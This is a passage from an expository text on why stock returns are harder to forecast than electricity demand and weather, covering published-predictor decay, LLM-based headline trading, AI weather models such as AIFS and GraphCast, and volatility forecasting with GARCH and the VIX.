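Lo (2004), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, tries to reconcile market efficiency with the evidence that fear and greed affect investors. He treats investors as competitors who adapt to a changing environment, so a market becomes more or less efficient as conditions and the mix of investors change. Timmermann and Granger describe a forecasting method that succeeds, loses value and finally stops working, but Lo's account also allows a pattern to come back, for example after the traders who exploited it have lost money and left. His account is plausible but hard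 to test, because almost any sequence of good and bad years would fit it.

### What happened to 97 published predictors

Academic papers offer a rough test, because a paper's publication date shows when many traders could first have learned about a pattern. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 variables that 80 studies had found to predict which shares would do better than others. For each variable, it calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and selling the fifth predicted to do worst. It then compared returns during the years the original researchers had studied, between the end of their data and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

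The three periods help to separate the possible explanations for a pattern.

| Explanation | Return after the original data end | Return after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Data snooping | Disappears | Stays at zero |
| Fair pay for risk | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Pricing mistake that traders learn to correct | Unchanged | Shrinks or disappears |
| Average of the 97 variables | 26% lower | 58% lower |

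The average strategy earned 0.58% a month in the original data. Its return was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Few traders knew about the patterns before publication, so the 26% fall mostly measures how much luck and selection had inflated the original results. The 58% fall includes both this bias and the effect of trading, which leaves 32 percentage points for trading. Some traders read unpublished drafts or find patterns themselves, so trading may also explain part of the 26% fall. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit for the bias and 32 points as a lower limit for the effect of publication.

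With 42% of the original return left, the formula above gives an R² of about −0.16 times the original R². On average, a forecaster who kept using the published estimates would have done worse than one who ignored them.

Trading records suggest that traders responded to the papers. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and short sellers (who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply) concentrated more on the shares that the variable predicted would have low returns. The returns of a published strategy also began to move more like those of other published strategies and less like those of strategies not yet published. Statistical bias would not produce any of these changes. Returns also fell more for strategies whose original returns were higher, but this fits both explanations, since high returns attract more traders and are also more likely to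 have been inflated by luck.

The two percentages separate bias from trading only roughly. In the May 2013 version of McLean and Pontiff's paper, which covered 82 variables, the declines were only about 10% and 35%. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much a strategy's Sharpe ratio falls, and that the fall grows by five percentage points for each later year. This could mean that more money now chases each new paper, or that researchers have searched the same data so often that newer findings are more likely to be false. The other important variables in that analysis relate to overfitting.

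### Regulation and technology

Patterns in returns can also weaken for reasons unrelated to traders using them. In 1982, for example, US regulators made it legally safer for companies to buy back their own shares. Many companies later used buybacks to pay out money they might otherwise have paid as dividends. The same dividend yield therefore no longer corresponded to the same total payout to shareholders, and a model fitted to dividend yields and returns from earlier decades could fail even if no trader had ever used it.

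The effect of cheaper trading is harder to separate from feedback, in which traders weaken a pattern by using it. As trading costs fell and hedge funds grew, patterns that traders already knew became worth exploiting. Earlier research found that the returns of a dozen predictors declined after 1993, and attributed the decline to those two changes.

McLean and Pontiff therefore compared each strategy with the average of all their strategies in the same month, so that a fall in trading costs that hurt every strategy equally would cancel out. Published strategies still earned 0.31 percentage points a month less than in their original data, a fall of 53%. General changes in the market therefore explain little of the decline, although a new rule or technology could still have happened to hurt a particular strategy soon after publication.

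The cause of a change in a pattern matters for forecasting because trading on a profitable pattern weakens it, whereas a new rule or technology can weaken a pattern, strengthen it or create a new one. Electricity demand changes too, for instance when households install solar panels, but forecasts affect demand much less than they affect stock returns.

### Patterns that survived publication

Publication didn't remove the patterns entirely. The average strategy still earned 0.26% a month afterward, and McLean and Pontiff could reject the hypothesis that the returns had disappeared. They also cite a 2001 study that found the returns to momentum had increased since its discoverers published it in 1993. But another study found that index funds built on two other well-known patterns, the high returns of small companies and of shares that are cheap relative to accounting values, had not earned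 an abnormal return since those patterns were published.

Some patterns may survive because their returns compensate investors for risk. As Cochrane argued in 1999, investors who already hold as much of a risk as they want won't change their portfolios when they read about the reward for it. This may help explain why returns on strategies based on valuation ratios fell the least after publication, although a pricing mistake that takes years to correct could have the same effect.

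Another reason is that some pricing mistakes are hard to correct. Surviving returns were higher for strategies that relied on shares with low liquidity or high idiosyncratic risk, which is the volatility that comes from the company itself rather than the market or its industry. A trader can't hedge this risk by selling similar shares. For the same expected return, Campbell and Thompson's investor would hold only a quarter as much of a share with twice the volatility, so less money would push its price toward the proper level.

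Some of the remaining return isn't profit, because McLean and Pontiff measured returns before trading costs. A strategy that replaced all its shares every month would lose the whole 0.26% if opening and closing a position cost 0.13% of its value, since it would pay this on both the shares it bought and the shares it sold short.

### A language model reads the headlines

Language models are a more recent example of a new forecasting method spreading through a market. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 about 159,000 news headlines on 4,123 US companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They scored the answers as 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for uncertain. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, and the version of GPT-4 they used had training data only up to September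 2021. A model trained on later data could have recalled price changes instead of forecasting them, which is a form of look-ahead bias (letting a test use information that was not available at the time).

One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of a rival, Humana. A data vendor's software scored the news as positive for Humana, but GPT-4 classified it as negative because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

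In the latest version of the study, from October 2025, GPT-4's scores matched the market's first reaction to overnight news on 93% of days. Nobody could trade on this, because prices had already moved by the time the market opened. But prices then drifted a little further in the same direction. Buying shares with good scores at the open, selling short those with bad ones and closing both positions at the end of the day earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs, with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.97. The drift lasted about two days and was strongest after bad news and for small companies. It was absent after earnings reports, which many investors watch closely.

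The strategy replaced nearly all of its long and short holdings every day, so a cost of 0.1% for buying and selling a share lowered the Sharpe ratio to 1.29, and a cost of 0.2% made the strategy unprofitable. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit it.

Their theory divides investors into those who understand news at once and those who understand only part of it at first. Investors with a good enough language model can profit from this difference. As more investors use such models, their trades move the first price after the news closer to the model's valuation, and the profit shrinks. The record fits this theory loosely. The table includes a rough standard error for each Sharpe ratio, calculated as 1 divided by the square root of the number of years.

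| Period | Yearly Sharpe ratio before costs | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The total fall of 5.3 is about twice its standard error, so the decline was probably real, but its size and timing are uncertain. ChatGPT can't have caused the more than half of it that came between 2021 and 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang note that hedge funds were already adopting other generative models in 2022, and that market conditions may also have contributed. By Timmermann and Granger's definition, the profits from before 2023 don't show that the market was inefficient, because investors didn't yet have the model needed to earn them.

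*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) repeated the exercise with a different model, Llama 3.3, and Bloomberg headlines. A one-step improvement in the score predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher, close to the original 0.16. But these headlines predate the end of the model's training data, so the result could reflect the model's memory of what happened next and doesn't confirm that the pattern survives.

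Traders probably haven't exhausted the information in public text. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) used language models whose knowledge stopped at a fixed date to extract information from earlier public text. That information was related to companies' later results and share returns, even after allowing for standard valuation measures. Part of the relation to returns could be compensation for risk.

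### Pockets of predictability

If patterns come and go, a forecaster might do well by using a model only while it works. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann claimed in 2023 that this is possible for the US market. They reported long stretches in which nothing predicted returns, interrupted by "pockets" in which variables such as the dividend yield and interest rates did. They defend the claim in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba* (2024).

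The method used two regressions. The first used about the latest two and a half years of daily data to forecast the next day's return. The second tracked whether these forecasts had recently been more accurate than the average past return. If they had, the market was in a pocket of predictability, and an investor should use the forecasts.

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *Pockets of Predictability*, found that the code for the second step used data from after each date as well as before it. This can create pockets by chance alone. Suppose someone guesses a thousand coin tosses, and we mark the middle guess of every 51 in a row if most of the 51 were right. The marked guesses will be right more than half the time, because each is counted among its own 51. With the corrected code, Cakici and colleagues found that most of the original conclusions no longer held.

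Farmer and colleagues accepted the correction and explained that their program had included an old function with a misleading name. The corrected method found many more pockets, some only a day long. To reduce this noise, they shrank the forecasts toward zero and ignored pockets shorter than 21 trading days. With these changes, strategies using the four predictors earned abnormal returns of 2.7% to 5.5% a year, with Sharpe ratios of 0.48 to 0.71, compared with 0.46 for a strategy based on the average past return.

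Farmer and colleagues chose this form of shrinkage only after the corrected method had failed. In *The Devil in the Details* (2025), Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues tested 19,440 versions of the revised method to see how much such choices mattered. Most did much worse than the published one, and typical abnormal returns from 1990 to 2016 were close to zero even before trading costs. For one combination of predictors, shrinking the forecasts toward the average past return instead of zero cut the abnormal return from 4.5% to about 1% a year.

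Farmer and colleagues point out that pockets of predictability may exist even if nobody can recognize them in time. Recognizing them would probably be very hard because the signal is so small. Inside the pockets they identified, the dividend yield explained about 0.1% of the variance of daily returns. Detecting an R² that small takes about 16 years of daily returns, but the pockets lasted between a month and a little over three years.

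## Why electricity demand and the weather are easier to forecast

Traders weaken a pattern in share returns by acting on it, but power companies have forecast the evening peak in electricity demand for decades and it still occurs daily. The weather has weaker cycles than electricity demand, but meteorologists can measure the atmosphere worldwide and calculate how it will change.

### Why electricity demand is so regular

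Most people get up, cook and go to bed at about the same times every day, and many workplaces close at weekends. Electricity demand, which engineers call load, therefore follows daily and weekly cycles. Such cycles couldn't last in share prices, because traders would buy before each rise.

Public holidays interrupt the weekly cycle, but forecasters know their dates years ahead, and demand on a holiday usually looks like demand on a Sunday. Traders, by contrast, can't tell from the date of a company's profit announcement which way the share price will move.

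Temperature accounts for much of the variation in demand that the cycles don't account for. People use more electricity for heating on cold days and for cooling on hot ones, and forecasters can look up a good forecast of tomorrow's temperature. A widely available forecast of a company's profits is much less useful to a trader, because the share price already reflects it.

Demand also has inertia, because buildings take hours to cool down and the number of homes and factories barely changes from month to month. Share prices have inertia too, since tomorrow's price will be close to today's, but demand returns to its usual level after a disturbance, while a share price mostly doesn't. If a storm closes factories on Tuesday, they will reopen within days and demand will recover.

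Much of the remaining variation comes from individual users, and it largely cancels out when a forecaster adds up many of them. Let s be the unpredictable variation in one household's load, N the number of households, and c the unpredictable variation that all households share, for example because an evening turns out colder than expected. As a percentage of the average load, the typical error in forecasting the total is

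√(s²/N + c²)

If the error specific to each household is 100% and the error shared by all households is 2%, the total error is 100% for one household, 10% for a hundred, 2.2% for ten thousand and 2.0% for a million. Averaging helps a forecaster only if the shared part is predictable. A share index also averages over many companies, so good news about one can offset bad news about another. But the news that affects all the companies is mostly about the economy and interest rates, and it is no easier to forecast than news about a single company.

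Finally, demand hardly reacts to the forecast. A grid operator who expects a high peak at 6 p.m. arranges for more power stations to run, and people cook dinner as usual. Public appeals to save electricity during a shortage do change demand, but operators rarely need them.

### A small load forecast

An example shows how much each of these regularities helps a forecaster. Take an imaginary country with an average load of 50 gigawatts (GW). Its daily and weekly cycles have a standard deviation of 8 GW. Each degree of cold adds 0.5 GW, and the temperature varies around its seasonal normal with a standard deviation of 4°C. Load falls by 8 GW on each of ten public holidays a year. All other influences together have a standard deviation of 0.8 GW. For simplicity, assume that these other influences and the departures from normal temperature are unrelated to their values a week earlier.

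The forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow starts from the load at 6 p.m. on the same day last week and corrects it:

forecast = last week's load − 0.5 × (tomorrow's forecast temperature − last week's temperature) − 8 if tomorrow is a holiday

Suppose electricity demand last Thursday was 58 GW at 6°C. If the temperature forecast for this Thursday is 2°C, the cold adds 2 GW and the demand forecast is 60 GW. If this Thursday is also a holiday, the demand forecast drops by 8 GW to 52 GW.

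| Forecast | Typical error | Share of average load | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly average for every hour | 8.4 GW | 16.8% | 0% |
| Same hour last week | 3.6 GW | 7.2% | 82% |
| Adding temperature | 2.3 GW | 4.6% | 92% |
| Adding holidays | 1.4 GW | 2.8% | 97% |
| Averaging the last four weeks instead of using one | 1.2 GW | 2.4% | 98% |

The errors in the table come from adding up variances. For the forecast that repeats last week's load, temperature contributes 8 GW², 4 from each of the two weeks. Holidays contribute 3.5 GW², because the forecast is 8 GW too high on each holiday and 8 GW too low a week later. Other influences contribute 1.3 GW². The total is 12.8 GW², and its square root is 3.6 GW.

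If tomorrow's temperature forecast is typically wrong by 1.5°C, correcting for temperature cuts temperature's contribution from 8 to about 0.6. The holiday row is calculated for a forecaster who never uses a past holiday as the starting point and who misjudges the effect of an upcoming one by 2 GW. Averaging four weeks makes the starting point less noisy.

The temperature effect is also easy to learn. Once the cycles are removed, 25 days with unrelated temperatures give an estimate with a standard error of 0.8 / (4 × √25) = 0.04 GW per degree, or 8% of the true effect. By comparison, detecting a predictor that explains 0.5% of monthly share returns takes about 67 years of data.

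### Energy data that are hard to forecast

Not all energy data behave like a country's total load. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) collected 54 energy datasets, mostly from large European markets, and compared forecasts one, two and three days ahead. Most of the data came in 15-minute steps. The most accurate model overall was Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model, which is a large model pretrained on many series so that users can apply it to new ones.

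The researchers ran Chronos-2 zero-shot, meaning without further training. They ran it once with only the past values of each series and once with covariates, which are other series that help the forecast, here mainly weather forecasts and calendar data. To avoid look-ahead bias, they used weather forecasts available at the time instead of the weather that followed.

The error measure is the root-mean-square error divided by the average absolute value of the series, so 0.05 means a typical error of about 5% of the usual level. The table gives the median for Chronos-2. The benchmark also includes electricity prices, which are a different case because people trade on them.

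| Type of data | Past values only | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Load of countries, regions and companies | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| Gas, coal and battery output | 0.404 | 0.355 |
| Flows in power grids | 0.441 | 0.379 |
| Wind and solar output | 0.562 | 0.347 |
| Electric-vehicle charging | 0.748 | 0.740 |
| Heat | 0.761 | 0.762 |
| Households | 0.785 | 0.791 |
| Balancing services | 2.45 | 2.45 |

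Like any percentage error, this measure shows a load forecast's skill only when compared with how much the load varies. Obermeier and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 0.18 times the average for steady totals such as the load of a whole system, so always forecasting the average would give an error of about 0.18. An error of 0.038 therefore implies an R² of roughly 96%. For the steadier households, the standard deviation is about 0.9 times the average, so an error of 0.79 would leave about three-quarters of the variance unexplained.

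The difference between countries and households comes largely from averaging. The error fell steadily as Obermeier and colleagues combined more households, factories or charging stations. Errors also varied widely within each category. For load, a tenth of the errors were below 0.015 and a tenth were above 0.287. For heat, which includes both a city's district heating network and individual heat pumps, a tenth were below 0.11 and a tenth were above 1.08.

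Weather forecasts reduced the error for wind and solar output by more than a third, because tomorrow's wind and sunshine determine tomorrow's output almost directly. They barely improved the load forecasts, although temperature was the most valuable correction in the small example. That example started from the load a week ago, when the weather may have been quite different, whereas Chronos-2 also uses yesterday's load. Cold spells usually last several days, so yesterday's load already reflects much of the effect of tomorrow's temperature. Toto-2.0, a model that used no covariates, had the lowest median error for load, 0.036.

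More history helped only up to about 2,000 steps, or three weeks. A foundation model needs so little history because it has already learned from many other series what daily and weekly cycles look like. In this benchmark it also beat models trained only on the series they had to forecast. On load, two standard machine-learning methods, XGBoost and random forests, had median errors of 0.063 and 0.108 after training on the full history of each series. Learning from other series works here because daily cycles are similar in different places, whereas a pattern in one share's returns is much less useful for forecasting another's.

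Balancing services are the hardest category to forecast. Grid operators pay for them when supply and demand depart from the schedule. Suppliers base their schedules on forecasts, so the reserves mostly cover forecast errors. A supplier who could predict tomorrow's shortfall would buy more power today, which would remove part of it, much as traders remove predictable changes in share prices. The score of 2.45 exaggerates the difficulty, however, because operators use some of these reserves only occasionally, and the measure divides by an average close to zero. In a tenth of the tests, the measure exceeded 48 million.

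A label such as "electricity" is therefore a poor guide to how hard a series is to forecast. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *QuitoBench*, using records of computer traffic at Alipay, a Chinese payment service. They grouped the records by statistical properties instead of business area. The average error in the hardest group was 3.64 times that in the easiest, and the biggest influence on error was how evenly a series' variation was spread across frequencies.

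### Why one weather station is not enough

The weather can look much harder to forecast than electricity demand when each is judged only by its own past values. Feng and colleagues' estimates of predictability, given earlier, were 0.75 to 0.83 for electricity consumption and 0.23 to 0.35 for measurements from a weather station.

The two results cover different horizons because the test used the same number of steps for both datasets. The forecasts covered 4 to 30 days for the hourly electricity data and 16 hours to 5 days for the weather data, which was recorded every ten minutes. Electricity consumption was much more predictable over 30 days (0.78) than the weather measurements were over 16 hours (0.35). The history was always as long as the forecast, so the 16-hour weather forecasts were based on less than one full daily cycle.

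The five forecasting models in the study also did badly on the weather data. Their squared errors averaged two to three times the variance within the forecast period, compared with about 0.4 times for electricity. Some of the weather error comes from quiet periods, when a measurement barely changes and even a small error is large relative to the variance.

The low scores are due more to the limited information used in the forecasts than to the weather itself. A front moving at 50 kilometers an hour is 1,200 kilometers away a day before it arrives. The station's past readings contain few signs of it, but stations, ships and satellites farther away have already detected it.

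Feng and colleagues show the effect of missing inputs with an artificial series, the sum of six waves and a little noise. Their method estimated the predictability of this series at 0.12 when given the past of only one wave, and at 0.85 when given the past of all six.

Shu and Lampos (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Predictability Quantification of Multivariable Time Series*, include the other inputs in their measure from the start. They search the past for times when all the inputs were similar to the present ones, and check whether similar developments followed. They tested this on the temperature about 1.5 kilometers above the ground at 20 locations, using either five variables from the location itself or 45 from the location and eight neighboring points. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96 with how well models forecast the temperature.

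### How weather centers make a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) starts from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, called the analysis. To make the analysis, the center adjusts its own recent forecast of current conditions to fit the latest observations from satellites, weather balloons and ground stations. Its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), then applies the laws of motion, heat and moisture to the analysis, step by step, at points about 9 kilometers apart.

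Better observations improve weather forecasts. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IFS began using temperature readings from ground stations in a 2024 upgrade. Together with changes to the model, this improved winter temperature forecasts in the northern hemisphere by 11% one day ahead and 2% ten days ahead. The improvement was smaller at ten days because small initial errors had more time to grow.

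In February 2025 ECMWF also began to issue forecasts from an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The AIFS learned from decades of past analyses how the atmosphere usually develops from one state to the next, instead of calculating this from physical laws. It still depends on the physics-based system for the analysis that starts each forecast. ECMWF researchers are working on models that forecast directly from observations, without this analysis. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as a rapidly evolving line of research.

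The AI model is now usually more accurate than the IFS. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors are 5–15% smaller in the medium range, up to about two weeks ahead. Its rain forecasts are as good as IFS forecasts made half a day to a day later. For temperature, wind and pressure higher up in the atmosphere, the AI models' advantage is about a third of a day.

The AIFS forecasts the positions of tropical cyclones better than the IFS but tends to underestimate their strength. Its 31-kilometer grid is also coarser, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the IFS "indispensable" for fine detail. In 2026 ECMWF introduced a second version of the AIFS together with an upgrade of the IFS. Its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) says the aim is to combine the strengths of the two approaches.

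Even weather models can go out of date. According to Haiden and colleagues, the lead of AI models over physics-based ones tends to shrink unless the AI models are retrained on newer analyses. But the physical laws don't change when people learn to use them, so the forecasts have kept improving. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) shows that errors in five-day forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 kilometers up have fallen by 40% since 1985. Near the ground, errors have fallen by about 1% a year. By contrast, the returns of share-trading strategies fell by more than half after the strategies were published.

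### How good weather forecasts are at each range

Meteorologists usually measure skill on anomalies, which are departures from what is normal for the place and time of year, so a forecast gets no credit for predicting that July will be warmer than January. They often report the correlation between forecast and actual anomalies, and consider a forecast of the daily weather pattern no longer useful once that correlation falls below 0.6.

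Haiden reports the error of IFS temperature forecasts five days ahead in 2025. In the US Midwest the typical error was 2.74°C, while the anomalies themselves had a standard deviation of 5.89°C. The forecast therefore explained

1 − (2.74 / 5.89)² = 78%

of their variance. In Siberia, where winters bring some very large errors, the typical error was 4.74°C and the forecast explained 55%. The ceiling worked out earlier for share returns, with free trading and a generous allowance for profit, was 0.33% for a single day.

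The table adds results for other horizons. The figures for North America come from a review at the end of 2025 by the consultancy Climate Impact Company, *Operational/AI Model Verification Report, North America, Past 30 Days*. They cover physics-based and AI models over only one month. The figure for day 9 comes from an AI model that Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trained for *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026).

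| Horizon | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–5 | Anomaly correlation of 0.95 to 1.0 in North America | Climate Impact Company |
| Day 3 | Average error in the position of tropical cyclones just under 150 km | Haiden and colleagues |
| Day 5 | Anomaly correlation for temperature of 0.88 in the US Midwest and 0.76 in Siberia | Haiden |
| Days 6–10 | About 75% as good as days 1–5 in North America | Climate Impact Company |
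| Day 9 | Anomaly correlation falls to 0.6 for an AI model | Hassanzadeh and colleagues |
| Days 11–15 | About 50% as good as days 1–5 in North America | Climate Impact Company |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | Slight skill for average conditions, with little sign of improvement | Haiden and Chevallier |

Weather centers can also tell in advance how far to trust a forecast. ECMWF runs about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and the error tends to be larger where they disagree. According to Haiden and colleagues, the amount of disagreement predicted the error only moderately well one day ahead but well six days ahead. The share of very large errors in ECMWF's temperature forecasts has fallen from about 7% to 3% over 20 years.

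Errors in the weather forecast make electricity forecasts less accurate. In the imaginary country, a load forecast for tomorrow has a typical error of 2.4%. The error rises to 3.3% if the temperature forecast is as uncertain as a five-day forecast for the US Midwest, and to 4.4% if forecasters have only the seasonal normal temperature. Even then, the load forecast explains 93% of the variance in demand, because the daily and weekly cycles don't depend on the weather.

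### Chaos and the two-week limit

The weather follows known physical laws, but nobody can forecast its details beyond a certain point. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in a forecast's starting state grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this happens after about two weeks, however good the observations are.

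This limit exists because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. An error in the position of a thundercloud can spread within hours, while an error in the position of a storm system takes days. If every error instead doubled in two days, forecasters could forecast two days further ahead each time they halved the error in the starting state, and they could keep repeating this.

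Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems 2,500 kilometers across to those 5,000 kilometers across, and that each halving of the size multiplies the time by 0.63, as standard turbulence theory suggests. An error that starts at a tiny scale then spoils the whole forecast after

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The sum is finite, so the forecast fails after 13.5 days even if the initial error is as small as the flap of a butterfly's wings. A forecasting center that already observes everything larger than about 5 kilometers would extend its forecasts by only about three hours if it also observed everything smaller.

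AI models have provided a new way to test this limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used Google DeepMind's AI model GraphCast to forecast past weather, and adjusted the starting state until the forecast matched what had happened. With the adjusted states, the forecasts stayed skillful for at least 33 days. The study calls this an existence proof that some starting states allow accurate forecasts far beyond two weeks.

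Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because finding the starting state required knowing the later weather. The adjusted state may also compensate for mistakes in the model instead of describing the atmosphere more accurately. Vonich and Hakim (2026) recall in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* that adjusted states had cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average over 732 starting dates. When a different AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, started from the same states, the largest reduction in its error was 21%, on day four.

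They then left the starting state alone and made small changes to GraphCast itself for each date, which improved the forecasts by about as much. So the improvement alone doesn't show whether the errors came from the starting state or the model. Next, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models, and made the remaining corrections by changing GraphCast. The gap between the two models' average gains then shrank from 64% to 10%. This makes it more plausible that the remaining changes to the starting states correct real errors, but those changes were still found by fitting weather that had already happened.

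AI weather models also seem to lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument depends, which would make them poor tools for estimating the limit that this growth puts on forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues disturbed the starting states very slightly and measured how fast the forecasts separated. The smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but grew slowly in AI models, at a rate that didn't depend on the disturbance's size. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found something similar in four newer AI models that forecast probabilities. Errors did spread to larger scales, but the models struggled to reproduce the fast growth at the start.

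Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing growth to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes such as individual clouds. The AI model learns how these processes affect large weather systems on average without reproducing the errors they cause. The researchers tested this idea in a simplified simulated atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model trained on only the slow variables at coarse time steps forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than one trained on the full data.

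They saw the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that advance the forecast by 24 hours or by one hour at a time. The 24-hour version's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and the one-hour version's for only 2.0 days, although small errors in the one-hour version grew more like those in physics-based models. Part of the gap may arise because the one-hour version feeds its own output back into itself 24 times as often.

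This explanation would also account for the success of today's AI models, which learn to forecast the weather from only about 40 years of data. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather skillfully by learning from past data, and one estimate put the amount needed at about 10³⁰ years. The models need far less because they forecast only the large-scale weather, which changes smoothly enough for them to learn from a few decades of examples. So their success has not removed the limit of about two weeks for forecasting daily weather, although earlier work with physics-based models suggests that the limit may be somewhat longer.

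### Growing errors and fresh news

Next Tuesday's weather is already developing in today's atmosphere. A forecaster's main problem is that measurements of the atmosphere are slightly wrong and the error grows, so the forecast is excellent for tomorrow, useful for next week and nearly worthless for a particular day next month. Share returns, as explained earlier, are harder to forecast over the next day than over the next year. Almost all of tomorrow's return comes from news that isn't in today's price, so the error is large from the start.

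Some of that news may already exist. A retailer knows its sales for the month before it announces them, and a judge may have drafted a ruling weeks before reading it out. In principle, someone could collect these facts the way meteorologists collect temperatures and air pressures. But investors who traded on them would move the price before the announcement, whereas a new weather satellite improves everyone's forecast of a storm without changing the storm.

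## When a forecastable quantity is traded: volatility and electricity prices

Share returns and the weather differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of trading. Volatility and electricity are better for this comparison because forecasters can predict both fairly well, and traders can buy and hold some versions of them but not others.

### Forecasting the size of tomorrow's move

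In share prices, large moves tend to follow large moves. The standard formula for this pattern is GARCH(1,1), which the economist Tim Bollerslev published in 1986. It calculates tomorrow's variance, the square of volatility, from today's return r(t) and the variance σ²(t) that it gave for today:

σ²(t+1) = ω + α r(t)² + β σ²(t)

The weight α sets how strongly the forecast reacts to the latest move, and β sets how slowly the effect of earlier moves fades. The constant ω pulls the forecast back toward a long-run level.

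Suppose α is 0.08, β is 0.90 and the long-run volatility is 1% a day, which makes ω 0.02. If the volatility forecast for today was 1% and the share then falls by 4%, tomorrow's variance is

0.02 + 0.08 × 4² + 0.90 × 1² = 2.20

and its square root is a volatility of about 1.5%. On average the excess over the long-run variance then shrinks by 2% a day, so half of it remains after 34 trading days.

The forecast doesn't help predict the direction of the next move. The formula squares the return, so a 4% rise would have produced the same 1.5% forecast. In real markets, falls raise volatility more than rises do, and many modelers add a term for this, but the term only uses the direction of today's move to predict the size of tomorrow's. Investors might also demand a higher return in turbulent times. If they always wanted a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the expected return would rise from 0.025% to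 0.037% a day, which is tiny next to typical moves of 1.5%.

Judged by R², volatility forecasts long looked poor, mainly because nobody can observe a day's variance directly. The obvious stand-in is the squared return, but a share can have a turbulent day and still close where it opened. Even if GARCH with these weights were exactly right, its forecasts would explain only

α² / (1 − 2αβ − β²) = 14%

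of the variation in squared daily returns. A better stand-in is realized variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day. A trading day on a US exchange has 78 five-minute intervals. If volatility stayed constant within each day, the same forecasts would explain about 93% of the variation in realized variance. Actual forecasts do worse than that because news also changes volatility during the day.

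Realized variance is also a better input to forecasting models. The heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009, forecasts realized variance with an ordinary regression on its averages over the past day, week and month. The model has only four coefficients, so it has little of the estimation error that makes regressions of returns on many predictors forecast poorly.

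### Options put a price on volatility

Volatility forecasts are worth money even though they don't predict whether prices will rise or fall. An option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. Its owner gains from a large rise but loses only the price of the option in a large fall, so an option is worth more when traders expect larger moves.

By a standard approximation, an option to buy a $100 share at $100 a month from now is worth 0.4 times the volatility over the month times the share price. With a daily volatility of 1%, that is about $1.83. After a 4% fall, the GARCH forecast above averages 1.41% a day over the next month, and the option is worth about $2.58. Everyone in the options market can do this calculation, so the option's price jumps at once, and a trader who buys it the next morning has to pay for the predicted volatility.

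The Chicago Board Options Exchange calculates the VIX from the prices of options on the S&P 500 index. The VIX measures the volatility those prices imply for the index over the next 30 days, expressed as a yearly rate. A VIX of 20 corresponds to a volatility of 20% a year, or about 1.3% a day.

### An index nobody can buy

The VIX rises sharply in a crisis and then falls back over the following months. Hu and Jacobs, in *Expected and Realized Returns on Volatility* (2026), tested four models of the VIX on data from 1990 to 2022, fitting each to the earlier years and scoring it on the rest. Averaged over three ways of splitting the data, the R² was about 31% one month ahead, 15% two months ahead and 10% three months ahead. The simplest model, in which the VIX just moves back toward a long-run average, did about as well as a version of the HAR model. The simplest model's R² one month ahead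 was 38% when the test period began in 2011, but only 23% when it began at the end of 2017 and the Covid-19 crisis made up a large part of the period.

With the parameters that Hu and Jacobs estimate for their simplest model, the VIX has a long-run average of 19.7, and half of any gap closes in about 31 trading days. If the VIX is at 40, the forecast for a month later is

19.7 + 0.63 × (40 − 19.7) = 32.4

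which is a fall of 19%. As with share prices, an R² for the level flatters the model somewhat. But under the same model, the gap from the average explains about 19% of the variance of monthly *changes*, and a forecaster of share prices could never hope for that much.

The VIX can follow a predictable path without offering anyone a profit because, like the crop that spoils too fast to store, it can't be held. It is calculated from the prices of options that expire in about a month, and the VIX a month from now will be calculated from a different set of options. If it were a share, traders would sell it at 40 until its price was close to 32.

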